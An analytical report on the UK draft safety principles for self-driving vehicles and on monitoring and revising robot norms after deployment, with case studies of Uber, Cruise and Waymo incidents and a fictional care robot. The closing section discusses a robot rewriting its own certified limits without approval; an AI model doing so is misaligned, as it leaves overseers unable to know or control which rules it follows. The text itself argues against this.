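The Department for Transport also commissioned workshops with 84 people, described in its *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026). The researchers ran two workshops each in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk, one for drivers and one for people who don't drive. Participants watched a video, questioned an expert, and discussed road scenarios and kinds of safety evidence. They answered a survey before and after.

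The share of workshop participants who thought "careful and competent" was a reasonable benchmark for automated vehicles rose from 38% before the workshops to 73% afterwards. The share who thought the same standard could apply to people and machines rose from 55% to 89%. The sample was too small to represent the country, and the researchers did not intend it to.

The rise in support depended on how participants understood the benchmark. Many initially found the phrase "careful and competent" vague, and they disagreed about how good such a driver is. In Stirling, one non-driver put half of all drivers in this group, while others wanted a benchmark equal to the top 5%. The researchers then showed a chart that placed careful and competent driving well above average, as a "golden standard", and people accepted the benchmark only once they understood it this way.

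However, the law uses the phrase for the standard below which driving becomes an offence. The draft comes closest to defining it when it describes the human drivers suitable for comparison, who are unimpaired, not distracted and follow the rules. Many ordinary drivers fit that description when they are driving well. The public may therefore have endorsed a higher standard than the one the minister will apply.

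Participants mostly described good driving in terms of behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, and rarely mentioned casualty rates. Most drivers thought the majority of British drivers were careful and competent, but nobody in the Leicester non-drivers' workshop did.

### Where the public and industry disagreed

Workshop participants wanted someone independent to check the vehicles. In the final survey, 35 of the 84 chose independent certification or audits as the evidence they would trust most, and 16 chose real-world safety outcomes. Participants distrusted information from manufacturers, and nobody suggested that companies should set the standard.

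Industry respondents wanted Britain to avoid adding requirements to the new UN regulation on automated driving. Some thought comparisons with human drivers were unnecessary, since manufacturers would already have to submit a safety case. This view need not conflict with what the public wanted, provided an independent body examines the safety case properly. Some respondents doubted that this scrutiny would be strong enough.

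Respondents disagreed more sharply over data. Many respondents wanted companies to report near misses, which can reveal a danger before it causes a collision. Some industry respondents said such measures were neither useful nor practical for evaluating the vehicles. Workshop participants wanted safety data to be open to everyone, even if they might not read all of it themselves.

They also expected machines to do better than people wherever computers have an advantage, such as in reaction time and all-round vision. When the researchers described a road incident, participants rarely accepted any excuse for it. Industry respondents argued that nobody could measure a standard above "careful and competent".

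The summary seldom identifies the views of road-safety groups separately, so it is hard to tell how far they agreed with the public. Road user representatives submitted evidence of how bad driving harms vulnerable people. In its *Response to Department for Transport and Centre for Autonomous and Connected Vehicles’* consultation, the Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents also wanted the principles to support communication with the public. The department chose a narrower main purpose for the statement, which was to guide the minister.

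### The ten draft principles

The department found five themes in the responses and workshops: vehicle control, hazards, traffic rules, other road users, and road conditions. It added principles on matters specific to automated vehicles and on safety for everyone.

| Draft principle | Behaviour it includes | Main origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Follow traffic laws and the Highway Code | Obeying speed limits, signs and temporary restrictions | Traffic rules |
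| 2. Keep control at all times | Driving smoothly and stably, even in unexpected events | Vehicle control |
| 3. Predict, detect and respond to hazards | Acting in time, in a way that suits the situation | Hazards |
| 4. Adapt to road and weather conditions | Keeping safe margins | Road conditions |
| 5. Behave predictably | Signalling clearly and driving in ways others understand | Other road users |
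| 6. Improve road safety for all | Minimising risk, with no disproportionate increase for any group | The Act and a proposed fairness principle |
| 7. Interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk in a collision | Showing consideration for pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists, children, and older and disabled people | Other road users and the fairness proposal |
| 8. Interact safely with emergency services | Responding to instructions from them and other officials | Other road users |
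| 9. Drive autonomously only within design limits | Recognising the limits and having a plan for approaching them | Specific to automated vehicles |
| 10. Suit the territory | Using comparisons with human drivers from similar places and circumstances | Specific to automated vehicles |

Principle 6 differs from the other principles because no single vehicle can improve road safety across Great Britain. An examiner could check that a vehicle brakes for a cyclist, but could not observe its effect on the national casualty rate.

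### How a fairness principle became two safety principles

In its call for evidence, the department proposed a separate principle on equality and fairness. Of the 59 respondents who answered, 85% agreed and 10% disagreed. Many respondents wanted safety to improve for every group of road users, not just on average. Some feared that sensors would miss children because of their height, or fail to recognise wheelchair users and people with guide dogs. One suggested that the principle also cover fair prices and services in neglected areas. Opponents said that the UN regulation already dealt with fairness, or that fairness had nothing to do with road safety.

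Of the 55 respondents to a follow-up question, 80% agreed that the principle should focus on all road users. A couple of respondents thought vehicles might still need to treat some people differently, for example by taking extra care around children.

Workshop participants supported the idea in plainer language. Some drivers in Leicester wanted a third C, for "considerate". Non-drivers in Stirling worried about self-driving vehicles passing too close to cyclists, and drivers in Norfolk wanted the vehicles to recognise horses and motorcyclists.

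The draft principles do not mention equality or fairness. The department split the idea between principle 6, which covers how risk is shared, and principle 7, which covers how a vehicle behaves toward the people around it. In an outline earlier in the consultation paper, principle 7 protects "vulnerable road users", but the draft statement refers to those "most at risk in the event of a collision". The second version is clearer, since a fit young cyclist may not seem vulnerable but is still at high risk in a collision. The draft leaves out the suggestions about prices and service coverage.

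The drafting also weakened the protection against unequal risk. The department says better overall safety "should not come at the expense to safety of any groups", but principle 6 only rules out a "disproportionate" increase in risk, and the draft does not define the word. If total road deaths fell but pedestrian deaths rose, a pedestrians' group would call the increase disproportionate, while a manufacturer might point to the lives saved overall. Deleting the word would make the principle match its explanation, although the regulator would then have to allow for random yearly changes.

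### What the department left out

The department's usual reason for leaving something out is that the statement is about whether a vehicle can drive itself safely, and other rules can deal with the rest.

| Matter | Where the department puts it |
|---|---|
| Driving without human monitoring | Already implicit in the principles |
| Handing control back to a person | The wider regulatory framework |
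| Cyber security | The wider framework |
| Explaining the vehicle's decisions | Elsewhere, without saying where |
| Passengers' safety and wellbeing, including seatbelts | Other parts of the regime, such as operator licensing |
| Software updates and sharing lessons from incidents | Conditions of authorisation, for example |
| A numerical safety target | No target for now |

Of the 61 respondents who gave a view, 61% agreed with leaving out principles on human monitoring, cyber security and explanations, and 26% disagreed. Most of those who disagreed wanted a principle on cyber security, explanations or both. They argued, for instance, that defences against hackers need constant updating, while type approval is a fixed checkpoint.

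Handover seems the riskiest omission. A vehicle could satisfy all ten principles and still return control to someone with no time to understand the traffic. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes showed what can happen when designers expect too much of the person who must step in. The department intends to cover handover, but if different people write those rules later, they will need to check that the vehicle's limits under principle 9 match what a person can manage.

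Salisbury reports that the Institute of the Motor Industry objects to the draft because it sets no competence requirements for people who repair or recalibrate the vehicles. A badly aligned sensor could spoil even the best hazard detection, though such requirements probably belong in rules for garages.

The department gives several reasons for having no numerical target. Early British fleets will be too small to produce statistically significant results, collision rates vary between types of road, and some police forces have had problems recording collisions. Casualty figures also arrive too late to help with a first authorisation. These are good arguments against a target for crashes, but they don't rule out numerical requirements for behaviour, such as how far away a vehicle must detect a child at dusk, which engineers can measure on a test track.

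### How the minister will use the statement

A vehicle will face several checks:

1. In type approval, an authority checks the vehicle against technical standards and examines the manufacturer's safety management.
2. For authorisation, the minister decides whether the vehicle passes the "self-driving test". Someone must have designed or adapted it to travel autonomously, and it must be able to do so safely and legally.
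3. If the vehicle needs no person ready to take over, a licensed operator has to oversee its journeys.
4. Once the vehicle is in use, a regulator monitors it and can impose sanctions.

The statement matters most at the second step, where the minister must have "particular regard" to it. The draft sets no pass mark for individual principles, so the minister could presumably approve a vehicle that is weaker on one of them. After authorisation, a regulated company is responsible for making sure the vehicle still passes the test.

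The principles may also help the regulator decide whether to investigate a collision or punish a company. Each year, the minister must publish a report on the whole fleet's performance, including how consistent its behaviour is with the statement.

This arrangement depends on reasoning that nobody has yet tested in Britain. The department expects that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the fleet will be as safe as such drivers, and the roads will become safer overall. But some respondents warned that automated vehicles may vary less than people and so repeat the same mistake. A fault that looks minor in one test vehicle could recur in thousands of vehicles.

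Later consultations and regulations will have to settle how authorisation will work in detail, what data companies must provide, and how monitoring will measure performance. They will also have to cover operator licensing and the records that insurers need to work out whether the person or the system was driving.

### Criticisms and replies

The trade association ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) calls the draft a "strong and sensible foundation". Others may find it hard to build on because the principles are still vague. None states a trigger or a time limit, and developers must guess what phrases such as "safe margins" require. The researchers had recommended clear examples of how vehicles should behave in common and difficult situations, but the draft contains none.

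The department replies that people can observe and test behaviour. Britain's driving-test and vehicle-approval agencies have already adapted the framework that driving examiners use, initially to assess vehicles for commercial pilot schemes. The adapted framework could supply much of the missing detail. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete benchmark for lane-keeping cars, that of a driver good enough to start training as an examiner. Some workshop participants suggested a similar benchmark, such as the standard of an advanced driving test.

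The principles can also conflict. Non-drivers in Norfolk wanted vehicles to obey the law "unless avoiding an accident". Principle 1 has no such exception, although under principle 3 the vehicle should avoid harm. The minister can weigh one against the other when assessing a vehicle, but the developer needs to know which takes priority before writing the software.

The principles also don't expressly require a vehicle to make reasonable progress. In *London is the big test for driverless cars* (2026), the transport writer Christian Wolmar describes a test vehicle that got stuck on a single-lane street because it could not determine whether a parking car was in its way. Drivers in the Norfolk workshop had asked for vehicles that don't frustrate everyone else by being too cautious.

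Critics think the benchmark should require machines to drive better than a careful person. The department replies that nobody has defined a higher standard, and that setting one would go beyond the UN regulation and delay safety benefits. The first reply is weak, because the department concedes that no clear definition of "careful and competent" emerged either. The argument about delay is stronger, because people will keep dying in ordinary crashes while companies try to meet a stricter test.

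The department's own evidence suggests that a higher standard might not delay everyone. The department cites research by Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in the United States, covering 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. Waymo reports 85% fewer serious-injury crashes and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than for human drivers in general. These figures are for American roads, and other companies may do worse. PAVE UK, a campaign for public education about self-driving vehicles, proposes in its draft charter that they should "ultimately" be better than careful and competent drivers. The Act allows a higher standard, so a minister could raise it in a later statement, once Britain has its own data.

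Principle 7 names most of the vulnerable road users it should, but does not require proof that a vehicle can detect each group. Respondents pointed out that developers do not currently test systems on dummies with diverse appearances and behaviour. The department proposes to monitor the fleet's performance, but monitoring alone would reveal some detection failures only after someone had been hurt. Tests before authorisation should report results separately for wheelchair users, children and other groups that sensors may miss.

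The draft does less for disabled passengers than for disabled pedestrians. Research cited in the responses found that 21 of the 66 roles a driver performs are difficult to fill without a driver or attendant on board. In the House of Lords, a minister said that non-statutory guidance and permit conditions would cover accessibility for passenger services, because detailed regulation would be counterproductive for such new services. Westminster Brief's *Self-driving Vehicles* records the objection that companies were already specifying and building vehicles during the consultation. This objection seems right, because widening a door or adding a ramp to a finished vehicle is much harder than retraining an operator's staff.

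One brief principle covers emergency services. It mentions instructions from officials and is probably broad enough to include pulling over for an ambulance, which drivers in the Norfolk workshop had also asked for. Firefighters will need more practical details, such as how to move an empty vehicle that is blocking a hydrant. Only two emergency-service or police organisations answered the call for evidence.

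*Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (London Assembly Transport Committee, 2026) considers who should permit self-driving vehicles and on what criteria, including congestion, accessibility and road danger. Wolmar supports its call for more local accountability and complains that central government is dictating London's timetable. Local licensing authorities must consent to permits for taxi-like services, but the vehicles themselves are authorised nationally, and the draft principles give local authorities no part in that decision.

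### What the process has settled

The department has probably settled two disputes for now. The first statement will judge vehicles mainly by their behaviour, and it will set the benchmark at careful and competent driving, not higher. Judging behaviour has broad support, because both the workshops and most written responses described good driving that way. The government chose the level of the benchmark, and many people still dispute it. That choice would be more legitimate if the statement said plainly whether "careful and competent" means a law-abiding, attentive driver or the "golden standard" that workshop participants approved.

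Participants agreed that safety gains should reach every group, but the word "disproportionate" leaves the regulator to decide how much extra risk a group may have to bear. The disputes over near-miss data, handover, cyber security and access for disabled passengers have all been deferred to later rules. Waiting is reasonable for near-miss data, because the first deployments will show what is worth collecting. It is harder to justify for handover and accessibility, which affect the design of vehicles that companies are building now.

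Before Parliament votes on the statement, it should ask to see at least draft rules on those two subjects. The department's case for leaving the subjects out depends on other rules covering them, and MPs can't judge that case until they have read those rules.

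## Monitoring and revising the norms once systems are in use

A system can pass every check before approval and still encounter situations that nobody discussed. The people responsible for its norms need to find out when this happens and be able to change a norm without losing the safeguards that went into the first version. Aviation authorities revised the rule on collision warnings only after the mid-air collision over Überlingen killed 71 people.

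### What to watch

Five kinds of event are worth recording. The examples for ALMI are made up.

| What people notice | Example | Where the fault probably lies | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system broke a rule | ALMI calls for help five minutes after a fall, when the limit is four | The system | Software, sensors and motors |
| A near miss | The log shows that the arm kept its distance, but a resident had to snatch a hand away | The measurement | Whether the sensors detected the hand, and whether the limit measures the right thing |
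| A person overrode the system | Carers keep cancelling calls about burnt toast | The rule | Whether it needs another exception |
| A complaint | A resident's daughter objects to the robot filming her when she visits | The agreement | Whether anyone consulted visitors |
| The system obeyed the rule, but people think it acted wrongly | ALMI accepts a "no" from a confused resident, who spends the night on the floor | The rule, or the agreement if people still dispute the right response | Whether the group considered this case |

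If carers often cancel a robot's calls, that is a reason to review the rule behind them, but it doesn't prove the rule is bad. The carers might be cancelling calls because the smoke detector is faulty, for example. A reviewer needs a record of what the robot sensed, which rule it applied and what it did, as well as an account from the people who were there. The log alone can't expose a bad rule, because it will show no errors if the robot followed that rule correctly.

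Near misses are valuable because they are much more common than injuries, so a company that studies only collisions has much less to learn from. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the US road-safety regulator's summary of its investigation into the robotaxi company Cruise, counts 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians but only five collisions.

A lack of complaints is weaker evidence. Many of the people in Fleming and Brayne's study didn't press an alarm after a fall, and people like them may not fill in a complaint form either.

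### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The car was travelling at 44 mph when it detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before impact. Its software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded the record of her movements whenever the classification changed, so it kept predicting that she would stay still or travel along the next lane. The software could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk only if it had consistently classified them as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

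The software predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. It then delayed braking for a second because Uber feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, and it gave the operator no warning during that second. Uber had also designed the car not to brake hard if this would make a crash less severe but not prevent it.

The norm behind this design was roughly that the operator takes over when the car meets an emergency it can't handle. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the car as the probable cause, and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It also blamed Uber for failing to guard against automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that usually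 works. Uber had cameras that could show whether operators were watching the road, but rarely checked the footage. The company had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during tests, and had cut the crew from two operators to one less than five months earlier, according to Fortune (2019).

The operator did not meet the norm, but the norm was also a poor basis for the design. After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator, monitored operators' attention in real time and left Volvo's emergency braking on. The new software kept its record of a person's movements when it reclassified them, and could brake hard to reduce the severity of a crash. Uber told investigators that this software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact.

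The better tracking probably matters more than the new braking rule. Uber's software also limited how quickly braking could build up. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that if the car had started braking when the software predicted a collision, it would still have hit the pedestrian at about 35 mph under this limit, or at about 18 mph if the brakes had reached the software's maximum immediately.

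The NTSB also recommended that Arizona require companies to submit a plan for managing inattentive operators before it lets them test. The state had no safety-focused approval process at the time.

### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a car struck a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi ran over her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the taxi pulled over with her trapped underneath, dragging her 20 feet (Fortune, 2024). She survived with severe injuries. Engineers hired by Cruise found that the software had been wrong about where she was, which part of the taxi had hit her and where the taxi was (Carrier Management, 2024).

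The norm was roughly that the car moves out of traffic after a collision. This makes sense after a minor bump, but the norm needed an exception for when someone might be under the car. The exception also has to apply when the car can't locate a person it has just hit, because they could be underneath. A stopped car may block an ambulance, though, so someone has to be available to check the scene and decide when the car can move.

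Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles in November 2023 and said that the updated version would have kept the vehicle still in this crash. By the time NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025, Cruise had gone out of business, so nobody will learn from everyday use how well the new rule works.

Cruise also failed to tell regulators promptly what had happened. California suspended its driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise acknowledges in its account of the suspension that one reason was the state's claim that the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Regulators rely on operators for much of their information, so a company that withholds the worst part of an incident undermines monitoring.

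### Waymo and school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals, and to stay stopped. Waymo designed its cars to do this. It also designed them not to hold up priority vehicles, which include school buses.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains how the norm of staying stopped for a school bus came into conflict with the norm of keeping out of the way of priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out. Both norms were reasonable, but the software did not reliably put staying stopped first.

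On 22 September, Waymo's own monitoring found the first known case of one of its cars passing a stopped school bus. That month, an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car driving round a stopped school bus, and the footage led NHTSA to open an investigation in October, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. Waymo decided on 30 October to release a fix ahead of schedule and installed it between 5 and 17 November.

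Austin Independent School District's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter to Waymo dated 20 November, reports 19 violations since the start of the school year. Five came after Waymo had assured the district on 5 November that updates were in place. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Waymo was still installing the updates until 17 November, so its assurance was premature, but these five violations don't prove that the updates had failed.

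The district demanded that Waymo stop operating while children travel to and from school. Waymo refused because it believed its fixes were sufficient, as Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports. In December, it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, which already had the new software. Waymo reported no collisions.

*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that the violations continued even though Waymo had tested its software on the district's buses in December. The district had counted 24 violations by mid-January.

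One of these later cases had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo car that stopped correctly for a bus on 12 January and then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Giving priority to staying stopped can't prevent this if a person tells the car there is nothing to stop for. The team needed a rule for doubtful cases, such as keeping the car stopped until a second person has looked.

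Five human drivers passed the same bus. That is relevant context for Waymo's record but doesn't excuse it, because the norm comes from the law rather than from what drivers usually do.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was fully installed. The inquiry, which has not yet reached a conclusion, will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

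Waymo says it has received no citations since March. This is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a violation leads to a citation only if someone records and reports it. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that NHTSA kept the total number of incidents confidential. Parents therefore can't work out how often the cars pass a stopped bus, or whether the rate is falling.

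### What the emergency services asked for

San Francisco's fire department complained repeatedly in 2023 that robotaxis were driving into emergency scenes or blocking crews. In January, firefighters broke a Cruise car's window to stop it driving over their hoses. In August, the department reported that two stationary Cruise cars had delayed an ambulance, though Cruise said the ambulance had room to pass. Police had trouble ticketing robotaxis because California's traffic ticket system assumed that a car had a driver.

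A California law passed in 2024, Assembly Bill 1777, turned several of their requests into rules from July 2026.

| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| Let crews reach someone who can control the car | Companies must staff an emergency phone line and fit a two-way voice link in each car |
| Keep cars away from emergency scenes | Officials can send a company the boundaries of an area, and it must direct its cars to leave or avoid the area within two minutes |
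| Hold someone responsible for traffic violations | Police can issue a notice to the company, which must pass it to the state regulator, but the notice is not a fine |
| Slow the expansion of robotaxis until they cause fewer problems | Refused: in August 2023 the state let Cruise and Waymo charge for rides across the city at all hours |

The two-minute limit should keep many cars from entering a scene, but it helps less when a fire crew arrives to find one already parked across a hydrant, because the crew then depends on how quickly someone answers the phone.

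### A procedure for revising a norm

Suppose ALMI accepts a refusal from a resident with dementia, and a carer finds her on the floor the next morning. The care provider could revise the fall rule in six steps:

1. Start the review because a trigger agreed in advance has occurred, here harm after a refusal. Other triggers might be a set number of overrides, a change in the law or a new group of users.
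2. Restrict the system while the review continues. For example, every refusal from a resident with dementia could go to a human responder, if the provider has staff to answer.
3. Consult the people who agreed the old rule, the person it harmed or someone who can speak for her, and anyone the new rule would burden. Residents who can decide for themselves may object to losing their right to refuse because of someone else's accident.
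4. Check the whole rule set for new conflicts, then test the new behaviour, including the case that started the review.
5. Get approval from someone who did not write the change. The provider's safety lead might approve a new reminder time, but a change to when the robot calls for help should go back to the certifier.
6. Tell residents, families and staff what will change and when, let residents withdraw, and set a date to check whether the new rule works.

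Companies often want to skip the second step because it costs them business, but Waymo has shown that it is practical. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a faster road. According to NHTSA, Waymo tightened the cars' weather limits and updated their maps while it worked on a permanent fix. A separate NHTSA recall notice reports that Waymo also restricted freeway driving after finding that cars might enter closed construction zones. Waymo could reasonably have taken a similar measure in Austin by pausing service near schools for a few hours a day until it and the district agreed that the fix worked.

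### Why a small change can invalidate old evidence

Waymo's August release changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. This made the rule about school buses conflict with the rule about priority vehicles, although neither rule had changed. Any earlier tests at school buses were evidence only of how the rules worked with the old predictions.

If a fleet has stopped correctly for 1,000 school buses in a row, and the encounters are independent, engineers can be 95% confident that the violation rate is below about 3 in 1,000. After a relevant software change, they can no longer assume that this limit holds. A large robotaxi fleet might meet another 1,000 buses within days, allowing engineers to test the limit again. For ALMI, it would take a year to observe 1,000 falls among 250 users if each fell four times a year, so a care provider has to rely much more on proofs and simulations.

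Calinescu and colleagues propose keeping the rules separate from the rest of the robot's software, so that engineers can update them without retraining the whole system. A change then takes less work, but engineers still have to check its effects. Even the small revision to ALMI's fall rule required the robot to recognise whether someone was responsive, which no earlier test had covered.

Some evidence remains valid after a change. For example, a proof that ALMI's arm stops in time should still hold if the deadline for emergency calls changes. But the recorded links between rules and tests may not include connections nobody expected, such as the one between prediction software and school buses. Engineers should therefore rerun a fixed set of tests covering the most dangerous situations after every change, however unrelated it seems.

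### Norms that adapt during use

Some researchers want systems to adjust to each user or place without a full revision. Their proposals differ in how much freedom they give the machine.

The most cautious approach is for a system to recognise when its approval no longer applies. *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Collins and colleagues, 2018) proposed giving a robot one model of how its parts should work and another of the limits within which a regulator approved it. If a sensor that should report 20 times a second drops to 10, the robot can tell its operator, rely on other sensors or change its task, but it doesn't approve itself for the new conditions.

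A system can also switch between versions of a behaviour that people have agreed in advance. In the software that Casadei and colleagues built for the curtain rule, one component detects changes in the situation and another activates the matching version of each task. They wrote it for a widely used robotics platform but reported no trials with users.

The most ambitious idea is for a robot to learn new norms from the people around it and update its own rules. Calinescu and colleagues list this as an open problem, because the robot would have to recognise that a norm had changed and adapt without losing the guarantees engineers had proved before deployment.

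The case for flexibility is that people differ in ways designers can't discover beforehand. One resident may want an ambulance after every fall, while another wants the robot to ring her daughter. A single compromise would suit neither. Human carers learn such preferences within days, and a robot that needs a committee's permission to do the same will annoy people, who may switch it off. Slow approval can also keep a rule in force long after everyone knows it is bad.

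But a certifier approves particular limits based on particular evidence. If the robot rewrites those limits, residents are living with a system that nobody has approved. The change may also be too gradual for anyone to notice. A robot that learned from a resident's repeated refusals might stop offering to call for help even as her dementia made those refusals less reliable. After an injury, investigators might not be able to tell which rule the robot had been following.

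Letting people choose from approved versions of each rule avoids much of this, but the number of combinations to check grows quickly. Ten rules with three versions each give 59,049 combinations. At a minute per combination, one computer would need 41 days to check them all for conflicts. Engineers could reduce the work by offering a few complete sets of rules instead.

The robot could reasonably adapt small things freely, such as how it addresses someone or when it reminds them about lunch. For more serious rules, residents could choose between approved versions, and someone independent could make sure they understand the choice. The robot should not change a limit that protects someone's life or their right to refuse help, even if the change seems more cautious, because cautious limits can also cause harm. It can still collect evidence for a revision. For example, if a resident refused help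 after five falls in a month, ALMI could suggest that her carer talk to her about it, and keep following the current rule until people changed it.
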